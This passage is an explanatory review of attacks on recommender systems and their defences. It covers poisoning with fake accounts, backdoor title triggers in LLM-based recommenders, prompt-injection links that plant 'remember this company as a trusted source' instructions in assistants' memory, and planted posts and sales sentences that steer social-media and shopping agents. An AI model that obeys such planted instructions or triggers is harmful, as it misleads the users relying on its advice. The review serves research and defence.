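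In the imaginary shop, Ana's vector is (2, 0.5) and the saucepan's is (0.5, 2), so her score for the saucepan is 2. A camping kettle with the vector (1.6, 0.8) would score 3.6. Suppose many fake accounts buy the kettle and the saucepan together, and retraining moves the saucepan's vector halfway to the kettle's, to (1.05, 1.4). Ana's score for the saucepan rises to 2.8, although her own history has not changed. If the fake accounts also make the kettle more attractive to campers, the saucepan benefits again.

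The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate on part of the platform's data.
2. For each candidate trigger, the software runs one round of optimisation and records how far the attack loss falls. The item with the largest fall is the easiest to promote and becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker creates fake profiles with random histories and adds both the trigger and the target to them.
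4. The software adjusts the rest of each profile to minimise a weighted sum of two losses, *α* × (loss for the target) + (1 − *α*) × (loss for the trigger).

Mao and colleagues set *α* to 0.5, but the choice hardly matters, since values from 0.1 to 0.9 gave hit ratios between 0.95% and 1.04%. The choice of trigger matters more. When they chose one by comparing its current popularity inside and outside the target group, the attack lost about half or more of its effect against WRMF. Testing all 20,679 books as triggers took almost three and a half hours, but testing only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95% of the effect.

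They ran the attack on Amazon data for books and for arts supplies, on data from the games shop Steam, and on MovieLens-1M. The attacker saw half of each dataset and used WRMF as the surrogate. The victims were WRMF and two neural networks, ItemAE and Mult-VAE, which learn to compress click histories and reconstruct them. For comparison, Mao and colleagues ran Tang and colleagues' attack with the same number of accounts. These are the HR@20 results against WRMF:

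| Dataset | Nominal ratio | Fake accounts | No attack | Tang and colleagues' attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 0.1% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon Books | 0.05% | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |
| Amazon Arts | 0.1% | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Amazon Arts | 0.05% | 4 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Steam | 0.1% | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| Steam | 0.05% | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.83% |
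| MovieLens-1M | 0.1% | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.05% | 1 | 5.82% | 5.36% | 6.20% |

The best-known results are for Amazon Books, where IndirectAD reached 1.1429% and 0.3810% of target users while the older attack reached none. IndirectAD also transferred to both neural networks, reaching 0.76% of target users on each with ten accounts.

Mao and colleagues' attacks used very few fake accounts, fewer than the stated ratios suggest. An attack at 0.05% on the 6,040 users of MovieLens-1M should need three accounts, but they used one because they calculated the budget from only the half of the users that the attacker could see. They trained the victim recommender on the full dataset, so the true ratios were about half the stated ones.

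The number of people reached is small too. The headline figures come from tests in which the attacker targeted one of ten clusters of users with similar tastes. The hit ratios for books in these tests are all multiples of about 0.095%, or one person in 1,050. If the cluster had 1,050 people, ten fake accounts reached 12 of them and five reached four. When the target group was a random third of all users, the hit ratios fell to 0.40% with ten accounts and 0.01% with five, and the latter is less than one person.

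Effects this small are hard to distinguish from chance variation. On MovieLens-1M, the hit ratio with no attack was 5.36% in one set of runs and 5.82% in the other. That 0.46-point difference is larger than the 0.38-point gain from the single fake account.

A second set of tests on Amazon Books, again with WRMF as the victim and with random target users, gives a closer comparison with the older attack. This time Tang and colleagues' attack scored 0.31% with ten accounts, against 0.74% for IndirectAD. With five accounts the scores were 0.15% and 0.19%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. A version of IndirectAD that put the trigger and target together in only some of the profiles did better, at 0.27%. The case for IndirectAD is therefore fairly good with ten accounts (0.1%) and much weaker with five (0.05%).

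### Is there a 1% threshold?

Some earlier attacks needed fake accounts equal to far less than 1% of a platform's users, although Mao and colleagues write that such attacks needed more than 1% to have a noticeable effect. Fang and colleagues used 35 accounts on Yelp, and in 2004 Lam and Riedl raised predicted ratings by a full point with 25. Each number was 0.3% of users. Those attackers had advantages that IndirectAD's attacker lacks, such as the complete ratings table or a target system that relied on nearest neighbours. There is better support for the narrower claim that an attacker with half the data and no knowledge of the model can succeed with less than 1%.

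A poisoning ratio of 1% does not guarantee success either, as Xie and colleagues' results on Amazon books show. The number of accounts an attack needs depends on the model, the size of the catalogue, the popularity of the target and the attacker's knowledge, none of which the ratio includes.

The ratio matters most when people apply these results to large platforms. On a service with a million users, it determines whether an attacker needs to open 10,000 accounts or 500. Li and colleagues used film data from 138,000 users, but most of these experiments were much smaller, and IndirectAD never used more than 15 fake accounts. Researchers don't yet know whether the ratio stays constant as a platform grows, and the mathematics of matrix factorisation suggests that it may not.

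With star ratings, an item's vector depends directly on the people who rated it. In a simplified model where every user's vector is the number 1 and large numbers aren't penalized, raising one fake rating by a star raises the item's value by 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of other people who rated it. If nine other people rated a product, its value rises by a tenth of a star, whether the shop has a thousand customers or a million. An attacker promoting an obscure product on a huge platform might therefore need far fewer than 500 accounts.

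Models that learn from clicks, like WRMF, behave differently because every user who has not clicked on an item counts slightly against it. A million such users add up, even if a missing click has only a twentieth of the weight of a click, as in one of Tang and colleagues' tests. Large platforms also tend to have more items competing for the same 20 places. Both effects raise the number of fake accounts an attack needs.

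Mao and colleagues say that their results are not direct evidence about commercial platforms, and that they did not model the cost of registering accounts, checks on the timing of clicks, or systems that detect bots and fraud. Their experiments added every fake profile directly to the training data. If a platform removed half of the fake accounts before training, the attacker would have to open twice as many to get the same number through.

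## What changes when a language model makes the recommendations?

In the experiments described so far, attackers could enter only numerical ratings or clicks, and they needed accounts to do so. A language model also takes text as input, so a seller may change who sees a product by rewriting its description, without opening any fake accounts.

Recommenders use language models in several ways, and each gives outsiders different things to write to:

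| Design | How it chooses | What an outsider can write to |
|---|---|---|
| Text-based ranking | Compares the text about each item with a summary of the user's taste | Titles, descriptions, tags and reviews, plus click histories if the operator trains the model on them |
| Generative recommender | Produces the code of the next item, one piece at a time | Click and purchase histories |
| Assistant or agent | Answers questions, or browses and buys for its user | Web pages, listings, posts and links, and through them the assistant's memory |

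### Changing the tags on a film

A language model can't process a whole catalogue for every request, so many text-based recommenders fetch a shortlist first, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In a film recommender, an embedding model turns the text about each film into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system averages the vectors of the films a user has liked, fetches the films closest to that average, and reranks them. Anyone who can edit a film's text can therefore change its vector, which can affect whether the film is fetched.

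Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, tested an attacker who can edit nothing but tags. They used MovieLens data on 365 users and 3,079 films, and changed one, three or five tags per film, trying to make popular films resemble obscure ones and obscure films resemble popular ones. Each candidate tag *t* for film *i* gets a score:

$$\log\left(\frac{P(t \mid \text{target class})}{P(t \mid \text{original class})}\right) \times \text{similarity}(t, i)$$

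(The full formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If a tag is four times as common among obscure films as among popular ones, the first factor is log 4, or about 1.39. The second factor compares the tag's meaning with the film's, so that a zombie film gets a tag from an obscure horror film rather than a tag about ballet.

The attack demoted popular films slightly. With five tags changed, the final list contained a popular film that the user had actually rated in 24.0% of cases, down from 27.1%. The attack failed to promote obscure films, for which the same measure fell from 7.6% to 3.0%, though these percentages are consistent with a sample of only 66 cases, in which hits fell from five to two. Drawing the tags from the whole catalogue instead of from similar films backfired, raising the figure for popular films to as much as 40.6%. The experiment also lets the attacker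 edit any listing in the catalogue, whereas a seller can usually edit only their own.

About 70% of the films had no tags, which makes a single added tag unusually influential. Nazary and colleagues had a language model write a description of every film and extracted new tags from it. They call this a partial defence, but with the extra text, the attack cut the hit rate for popular films from 35.9% to between 17.2% and 19.8%, a much larger fall than without it. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) instead recommends checking where item text came from. A platform that logs who changed each tag, and when, can at least undo a suspicious batch of edits.

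### A trigger in the title

Operators often train a language model further on their own users' histories, which lets an attacker combine false text with false user behaviour. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) uses this combination to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that does nothing until a particular trigger appears. The backdoor promotes any item that carries the trigger, whereas the poisoning attacks in earlier sections promote an item chosen in advance. Whoever planted the backdoor can therefore sell the trigger. In the paper's example, an engineer at a shopping site plants the rule and then tells paying retailers which few characters to add to their product titles.

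The attacker adds the trigger to several items' titles and creates fake users with random or copied histories. In each fake example, the correct next recommendation is an item with the trigger. The model learns from these examples that the trigger matters more than the user's taste. It also learns from the genuine examples to recommend normally when the trigger is absent.

Ning and colleagues tested this on LLaRA, a recommender that combines a language model with item vectors, and made 1% of the training examples fake. They then added the trigger to one randomly chosen candidate in each test and counted how often LLaRA recommended it. A clean model recommended it in 1% to 7% of tests, and a poisoned model in 96% to 99%. Accuracy on ordinary requests did not fall, so an operator watching accuracy would not notice the attack. In a second recommender, TALLRec, one poisoned example was enough,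 but that was about 6% of the 16 training examples.

They also compared defences. The table gives the results for a trigger of a few characters at the end of the title. Success is how often the model recommended the marked item, and accuracy is how often its first choice was right when no trigger was present:

| Dataset | No defence: success / accuracy | Rewrite every title | P-Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
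| Last.fm | 99.2% / 50.4% | 4.5% / 30.1% | 0% / 41.0% |
| MovieLens-1M | 95.7% / 47.4% | 2.2% / 27.1% | 0% / 42.1% |
| Steam | 99.5% / 43.9% | 5.4% / 33.4% | 0% / 41.8% |

Rewriting every title with a language model destroys the trigger but also removes information the recommender needs. P-Scanner, a defence from the same researchers, removes only items whose titles contain something out of place. To train it, one language model generates triggers and another learns to detect them, then the first generates more of the kinds the second missed. The scanner can check the catalogue in advance, so it doesn't slow down recommendations. It does reduce accuracy somewhat, and a trigger that reads like ordinary sales copy would presumably be harder to find. Adding a safety instruction to the recommender's prompt had almost no effect, probably because the poisoned model had not learned to associate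 the trigger with an attack.

### Writing the next item's code

A generative recommender represents every item as a short code of several tokens and recommends items by generating their codes, instead of scoring a list of candidates. Items with similar features tend to share the first tokens. In an example from *AlignPoison*, a digital caliper and a digital angle gauge have three-token codes with the same first token. The model takes the codes of the user's past items as input and generates a new code token by token, much as a language model generates a sentence. At each step it keeps only the most probable partial codes, and the codes it completes become the recommendations.

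The model learns which items tend to follow which, so an attacker can teach it a false sequence. In a first test on Amazon's industrial products, the attacker expanded the training data by 1% with histories of random items that ended with the target. This raised the target's hit rate in the top 10 by 0.1 percentage points. Placing a popular product, the trigger item, immediately before the target raised it by 43.3 points. The measure covers only users whose latest item is the trigger, so it isn't comparable with hit rates for all users. But it is relevant to a seller who wants a product recommended whenever somebody has just bought a best-seller.

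The rest of the attack concerns what comes before the trigger, which *AlignPoison* calls the prefix. A false sequence pays off only when genuine users have similar histories, and it should work better if the model already expects the trigger at that point. The attacker can't see either quantity, but can estimate both by sending the recommender invented histories and reading its answers:

$$U(Q) = \phi(r(Q))^{w_r} \times \text{pop}(Q)^{w_p}$$

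*Q* is a prefix, and *r*(*Q*) is the trigger's position in the recommendations that follow it. The function *φ* is larger for better positions, and pop(*Q*) measures how often the prefix's items appear in the recommender's answers. The two exponents set the weight of each part. The attacker then spends most of the fake histories on prefixes with high scores. The table shows the gain in the target's top-10 hit rate, in percentage points:

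| Dataset | Share of fake histories | Best simpler attack | Chosen prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon industrial products | 0.5% | 22.7 | 36.7 |
| Amazon industrial products | 1% | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Amazon office products | 0.5% | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Amazon office products | 1% | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens short videos | 0.5% | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens short videos | 1% | 9.8 | 23.0 |

All the attacks in the table use the trigger, which accounts for most of the effect on the Amazon data. On both Amazon datasets, choosing prefixes helped more at 0.5% than at 1%, and made almost no difference on office products at 1%. On MicroLens, it added about 12 points at 0.5% and 13 at 1%. The way these models generate codes seems to matter. On office products at 0.5%, choosing prefixes by the trigger's position alone raised the top-3 hit rate by 11.2 points, compared with 4.8 for popularity alone and 16.6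 for both. But every system tested was generative, so the experiments do not show that such systems are easier to poison than older systems that also learn from sequences.

No tested defence stops this attack. A standard fake-account detector, set to flag 1% of genuine users by mistake, caught between 0% and 1.2% of fake accounts, about what chance would give. Limiting queries would not help much either, because on MicroLens an attacker with 100 queries did nearly as well as one with no limit, and the random-prefix version needs no queries. A platform could watch for an obscure product that suddenly starts following a best-seller in many users' histories, which is the one pattern that every version of the attack has to create.

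### Planting a preference in an assistant's memory

Chat assistants also make recommendations, for example when someone asks for a good accountant or a project-planning tool. Many assistants now remember their users' preferences between conversations. This memory is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants text where a language model will read it and treat it as an instruction. If the instruction is saved to memory, it can affect answers weeks later.

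Companies are already trying to influence what AI assistants recommend. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported on web links labelled "Summarize with AI" that open the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Some prompts included paragraphs of marketing copy. Over 60 days of reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic, the researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, including a security vendor. Free software for adding such links to a website was marketed as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

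These numbers are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links, how often an assistant saved the instruction, or whether any later advice changed. The researchers say only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that they could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. The sample comes from email, so it doesn't show how common the buttons are on the web. The sample is still better evidence of motive than most research on recommender attacks can offer, because these companies acted for their own purposes, not in a simulation.

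Microsoft lists several protections in its products, including filters that block known injection patterns and software that separates the user's instructions from outside content. The software then treats a command hidden in a web page as part of the page. Separation is harder with these links because the planted text appears in the box where the user normally types. The assistant would have to treat text filled in by a link as outside content until the user approves it.

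Users can also open the list of saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. This works however the memory was added, but few people would think to check after reading a blog post. Employers can search email and chat logs for assistant links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

### Agents that like, scroll and compare notes

Some people now let an AI agent run their social media account. The agent reads the feed and likes posts, and the platform's recommender learns from those likes. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, studied how an attacker could use this loop to fill an agent's feed. They used a simulated platform that scores each post like this:

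$$\text{score} = \text{similarity to the user's profile} \times (1 + \text{average similarity to recently liked posts})$$

Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.8 to the profile and a planted post has 0.6. With no likes yet, these are also their scores, so the ordinary post ranks higher. If the agent then likes several posts almost identical to the planted one, the planted post scores 0.6 × (1 + 1) = 1.2. The ordinary post's similarity to those likes is about 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so it scores 0.8 × 1.48 = 1.18 and now ranks below the planted post.

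The attacker therefore writes posts in stages. The first posts closely match the user's biography, and each later stage drifts a little further from it while staying close to the stage before. The attacker needs to know the biography but can plant all the posts at once, since the recommender will bring them up in order.

Xing and colleagues tested 50 user profiles with 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones divided into five stages, using six language models as agents. In runs of 400 rounds, posts from the last stage filled half the feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds, depending on the model. DeepSeek v4 Pro's feed reached that point sooner than most, even though the model liked planted posts about as often as ordinary ones. An agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw behaved similarly.

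Even when the attacker planted only last-stage posts, 40 of the 50 users saw some of them, compared with all 50 when there were enough stages. The simulation left out other users and the age and popularity of posts, all of which real feeds take into account. It measured what the agent saw and liked, but not whether the posts changed its behaviour in other ways. Giving recent likes less weight in the score may be a countermeasure, since it delayed the later stages in the tests. Averaging over 10 or 20 likes instead of five also delayed them, but by less.

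False content can also spread from agent to agent. Some experimental recommenders give every user and every item its own language-model agent, which updates a written memory after each encounter. In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) took control of a quarter of the agents in such a system, built on data from 100 MovieLens users. These agents promoted obscure concepts, such as Letterist cinema, that were easy to trace. In the standard set-up, the concepts reached the memories of 32% of the remaining user agents and 63% of the remaining item agents.

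Hu and colleagues then trained a detector to recognise compromised agents and cut off their outgoing messages. Contamination fell to 6% among users but only to 47% among items. In a sparser version of the system, where each user dealt with one film at a time, the defence did not help the item agents. The detector had also learned from labelled examples of the attack, which an operator would not have for a new attack.

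Some attacks weakened without any defence. When attackers changed only the wording of an item's description, the model tended to smooth out the changes the next time it summarised the item, but false claims in fluent prose survived. Systems built on newer models were harder to contaminate, probably because those models more often corrected the false content when they updated their memories. A quarter of all agents is far more than the 1% of accounts in most poisoning experiments, so these figures are better evidence of how contamination spreads than of how likely an attack is to start.

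### What one sentence is worth to a shopping agent

Shopping agents choose and buy products for their users, and sellers write much of what the agents read. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products. A second AI system, working for one of the sellers, rewrote that seller's product description after seeing competitors' sales data. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in 25% of the experiments. The average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. An equal split would give each product a 12.5% share.

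Position on the page also affected the agents' choices. Allouah and colleagues estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it, and GPT-4.1 about 2.8 times. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. Shuffling the products before the agent sees them would be more reliable, because no seller or shop could then count on a favoured slot. All the models tested have since been replaced, and an update during the study shifted one model's preference from the bottom row to the top.

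Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of a single sentence in money. They showed an agent two equivalent products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The final price difference is what the sentence is worth to the seller. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, switching the order of the products so that position would not distort the results. The table shows the price premium that each sentence offset for headphones:

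| What the added sentence claims | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

For GPT-4o, the claim of 10,000 customers was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. Claude Sonnet preferred the expert-endorsed product when prices were equal, but gave it up for a small saving. The agents also gave some weight to relevance. GPT-4o would accept a premium of only 1.9% for a coffee machine recommended by audio experts.

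The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the agent chooses between two nearly identical products and has little other information to compare them by. A real listing would also have reviews and competing claims from other sellers. Every claim in the experiment is true by design, so an agent that gives a claim some weight is not necessarily making a mistake.

Separating instructions from content would not protect an agent from a false sales claim, because the claim contains no instruction to block. The agent needs to know whether the claim is true. A shop can check "over 100,000 customers" against its own sales records before publishing the listing, but an agent comparing products across many shops has no access to those records.

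## What can be stolen or broken into?

Outsiders can sometimes recover parts of a recommender's training records from published data or from the recommendations themselves. They can also copy the model, or bypass it by using an employee's login.

### Finding one person among nameless ratings

In October 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to predict ratings. For the contest, it published about 100 million ratings from 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers. Netflix removed the names but left the films, ratings and dates. It told customers they probably couldn't reliably identify even their own records.

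Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that a stranger could. Suppose an attacker knows a few films that a colleague has watched, roughly what she thought of them and roughly when she rated them. The attacker's software compares these clues with every record and gives each one a score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\log n_i} \times (\text{closeness of ratings} + \text{closeness of dates})$$

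The sum runs over the films the attacker knows about, and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of subscribers who rated film *i*. A match on a film with 100 raters therefore counts 2.5 times as much as a match on one with 100,000. The software accepts the best match only if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the second best. Otherwise it reports that the colleague is not in the data.

Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks off. Two correct ratings, with dates accurate to three days, singled out 68%. A few clues are enough because hardly anyone shares the same combination of films. Suppose a stranger's record has an independent one-in-ten chance of matching each clue. Among 480,189 records, the expected number of strangers who match all eight is 480,189 × 0.1<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.005. A dataset ten times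 larger would need only one more clue to keep that number the same.

In these tests the clues came from the Netflix records. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried real outside information, using the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database users. They found two strong matches, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidate. Nobody confirmed the matches, but chance is a very unlikely explanation. One of the matched Netflix records contained ratings of political and religious films that the user had not made public.

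Netflix said it had also altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov checked the records of two acquaintances and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had been changed in one record and 5 of 229 in the other. Changing enough ratings to hide people would have made the data much less useful for the contest.

Attackers can sometimes identify films even when the titles are hidden as well. Some companies share only vectors that a language model has calculated from each item's description, since people can't read them. But an attacker can run public film descriptions through the same model and look for the closest vectors. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, tried this on 1,000 films, using a measure that equals 1 when the correct film always ranks first. When the encoded text included titles, an attacker with a list of titles scored between 0.95 and 1.00, depending on the model.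 The attacker could then find particular users from a few known ratings, much as in the Netflix case.

Rewriting the descriptions without names or titles cut the score to between 0.12 and 0.17. But an attacker who had plot descriptions still scored 0.43 to 0.51, and the rewritten text made the recommendations less accurate.

### Reading purchases from "related items" lists

A shop can reveal purchases without publishing any customer records. Many shops show a public list beside each product of what else its buyers bought. Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues (2011), in *You Might Also Like*, worked out how to infer one customer's purchases from changes in these lists. Suppose Ana has publicly reviewed a tent, a beekeeping manual and a Bulgarian cookbook:

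1. The attacker notes these three items, which Ana probably owns.
2. Each day, software saves the related-items list for each of them.
3. One day, a book on divorce law enters or rises in all three lists.
4. The software counts the lists in which the book rose. It gives more weight to obscure items, because a single purchase has little effect on a best-seller's list.
5. If the total passes a threshold, the attacker concludes that Ana has just bought the book.

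Few other customers own all three items, so Ana most likely caused the change. A higher threshold gives fewer conclusions, but a larger share of them are correct. On LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, Calandrino and colleagues followed three very active users for four months, starting with 200 known books for each. They could draw 58 conclusions per user with 50% accuracy, or six at 90%.

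The method relies on the effects of real behaviour, so it can be more accurate than a guess based on similar people. Calandrino and colleagues compared the two on Hunch, a site that asked users personal questions and published statistics on which answers went together. For simulated users, their method got 74% of the hidden answers right, compared with 34% for a standard statistical prediction. On Amazon, they drew 290,182 conclusions in a month, 787 of which had support from at least five lists. They could not check most of them, but they describe three cases in which the customer later reviewed the item.

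Large sites are probably safer, because many customers affect each list at once. Calandrino and colleagues simulated a shop with Netflix data but used only 10,000 of the 460,000 users, because accurate inference on the full set would have been difficult. Among users with at least 100 publicly known ratings, they recovered 4.5% of one month's ratings with 90% accuracy. Frequent updates help the attacker because each change reflects fewer people's actions. Last.fm, which updated its lists only once in four months, was a much harder target.

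An attacker can also use fake accounts to learn a user's private history from a recommender. If a site bases its recommendations on each user's *k* nearest neighbours, the attacker can open *k* accounts and give each the same eight or so items known to be in the target's history. Each fake account's nearest neighbours will then probably be the other fakes and the target. If so, any other item the site recommends to these accounts must come from the target's history.

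The strongest general protection against such inferences is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a system's outputs. For any result, it guarantees that

$$P(\text{result with Ana's data}) \le e^{\varepsilon} \times P(\text{result without Ana's data})$$

and the same with the two sides swapped. If *ε* is 0.1, her data can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. A smaller *ε* protects her better but requires more noise, which makes the recommendations worse. Lists that change every day are especially hard to protect because each new version reveals a little more. In 2011, Calandrino and colleagues considered a differentially private recommender with continual updates an open problem.

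Shops can also shorten the lists, since the lower positions are the most sensitive to single purchases, or update rare items only a few times a year. The delay would hide a sudden rise in an obscure book's popularity. Query limits give less protection. Hunch allowed 5,000 queries a day per key, while the attack needed 500 to 2,500 per target, and an attacker could get more keys.

### Was someone's data used for training?

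Membership inference tests only whether a model was trained on a particular person's data. The result can be sensitive if, say, everyone in the training data has the same illness. People can also use the test to check whether a company has used their data without permission.

The usual membership inference attack relies on models tending to be more confident about examples they were trained on. The attacker trains a substitute, called a shadow model, knowing which examples are in its training data, and uses it to learn what level of confidence indicates that an example was included. This fails on most recommenders because they show a ranked list without the probabilities behind it. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason that traditional attacks are poorly suited to recommenders.

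Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, found a way to infer whether a recommender had learned from a user's history, using only the lists of items the user chose and the items the site recommended. They turn items into vectors by matrix factorisation, then average the vectors in each list. The two averages should be closer for members, the users whose histories the recommender has learned from. They train a classifier to tell members from non-members using examples of both from a shadow recommender.

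The attack's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, reached a high of 0.987 on Amazon music data, when the attacker knew the algorithm and had similar data. Guessing scores 0.5. In one test on Last.fm, not knowing the algorithm lowered the AUC from 0.929 to 0.827. However, all the non-members in these tests received the site's most popular items, so the attack only had to distinguish personal recommendations from a best-seller list, a fairly easy task. *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) distinguishes the two directly, without a shadow model.

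Zhang and colleagues defend against the attack by showing newcomers a random selection from a longer list of popular items. This cut the attack's performance by more than 41% on the neural recommender, but by only a little over 12% on the item-based method. It also means newcomers see somewhat less popular items. Differential privacy would limit the attack by definition, since it makes the output almost the same with or without any one person's data.

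Recommenders built on language models can leak membership in other ways. In *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) attacked models fine-tuned on user histories. They trained a reference model to predict known members' data well while imitating the target on everyone else, which exaggerates the difference between the two groups. On MovieLens, the attack reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.68 for a shadow-model attack and 0.86 for the best existing attack on language models. The attacker needs 5% of the training records and the target's numerical outputs, neither of which an ordinary customer has.

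Other systems put a few users' histories into the model's prompt as examples. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular person's history was among them. In an early version of the experiments, asking Llama 3 directly gave the correct answer every time on all three datasets. Operators can block such questions, so the later attacks look like normal requests. One submits the victim's history and counts how many of the victim's past recommendations come back. Another replaces some of the history with unrelated items. If the recommendations hardly change, the original history is probably in the prompt.

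Both attacks need only the visible lists and prior knowledge of the victim's history and past recommendations. Telling the model to keep its prompt secret or having a second model screen the answers helped in only a few cases. The prompts contained at most ten users, so few people were at risk at any moment. An operator could avoid the problem by using invented histories, though this might reduce quality.

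### Copying the recommender

A competitor might be more interested in the model than in any one user. Yue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, showed how to copy a recommender that predicts the next item from a user's recent ones, without any of its training data. The copy trains on the ranked lists that the original returns for invented histories, and learns from their order alone to rank items the same way. If the original returns "kettle, lantern, saucepan" after "tent, stove", the copy should score those three items in that order and above everything not on the list.

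An attacker can easily invent plausible histories for recommenders of this type by adding a recommended item to the history and querying again. The finished copy is also a good surrogate because the attacker knows all its parameters. Yue and colleagues used their copy to attack the original successfully in two ways, by adding items to existing users' histories and by poisoning the training data with fake users.

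Query limits make copying slower and more expensive, but they also hamper researchers and businesses that use the service legitimately. They offer less protection against attackers who don't need a full copy, like the one in the *AlignPoison* experiments.

### Training on users' own devices

A federated recommender keeps each user's viewing history and user vector on their phone, so the company can't leak histories it never collects. The server sends out the shared item vectors, each phone calculates how its owner's data would change them, and the server combines the changes.

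This gives a dishonest participant more power than a fake profile has. In ordinary matrix factorisation, a rating changes an item's vector in proportion to

$$(r_{ui} - p_u \cdot q_i)\, p_u$$

Suppose a fake user has Ana's vector, (2, 0.5), and gives 5 to the saucepan, which has a predicted rating of 2. The change is 3 × (2, 0.5) = (6, 1.5). This change shrinks as the prediction approaches 5, so the false rating has less and less effect. A modified phone can skip the calculation and send (600, 150), a hundred times as much, in every round. It can also send genuine updates at first and switch to false ones later, as the malicious devices in *PipAttack* (2021) do.

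The attacker still has to know which direction will appeal to genuine users, whose vectors never leave their phones. *FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022) estimates those vectors from public behaviour, such as likes, follows and comments. The attack remained highly effective when 3% of users were malicious and only 1% of interactions were public. But 3% would mean 30,000 devices on a service with a million users, and it is far higher than the poisoning ratios in most of the fake-account experiments.

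The main countermeasure is robust aggregation, which reduces the influence of unusual updates. If the server caps the length of every update at 6.2, the false update (600, 150) has no more effect than the false rating's first update. The cap also slows learning from honest users with unusual tastes. Taking the median of the updates instead of the mean stops a few extreme values from dominating. But if only ten of 1,000 phones hold data on an obscure saucepan, 30 malicious phones would outnumber them three to one. Inspecting updates one by one might catch more attackers, but it can also reveal to the server which items each person has rated, which federated training was supposed to hide.

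### Accounts, staff and source code

Ordinary intrusion requires no knowledge of machine learning. A hijacked account has a genuine history and real followers, so it is more useful to an attacker than a new one and harder to recognise as fake.

In July 2020, attackers phoned Twitter employees, posed as the company's IT department and directed them to a fake login page. The New York State Department of Financial Services found that the attackers used the stolen logins to reach internal tools for managing accounts. Twitter said they targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45 and read the private messages of 36. The posts, from accounts including Barack Obama's and Elon Musk's, promoted a bitcoin scam. The attackers reached very large audiences without changing the ranking model.

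Staff can also abuse their legitimate access. US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with passing information about users to Saudi Arabia, and in 2022 a jury convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, who had received a luxury watch and $300,000. Prosecutors say the other, an engineer who left the country before he could be arrested, looked up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. His access let him see users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which could help a government identify anonymous critics.

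Companies can reduce both risks by giving fewer employees access, requiring a physical security key to log in, and having a second person approve sensitive actions. These controls slow down the support staff who restore locked accounts and the engineers who repair faults at night. Logging who viewed which account is less disruptive, but it only helps if somebody reads the logs.

Leaked source code gives outsiders knowledge of the system but no control over it. In March 2023, Twitter asked the code-sharing site GitHub to take down parts of Twitter's source code posted there. Such a leak can bring attackers closer to white-box knowledge and may expose passwords or flaws that help them break in.

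Attackers can also get in through software that a company downloads from others. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository under the same name as a component of PyTorch, which Meta and others use to build recommenders. PyTorch's maintainers reported that people who installed its test version for Linux during a five-day period could have received the malicious package, which copied files and login keys from their machines. The stable version was unaffected. A company can protect itself by installing only specific versions that it has checked, but this also delays urgent security fixes.

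## How much manipulation happens on real platforms?

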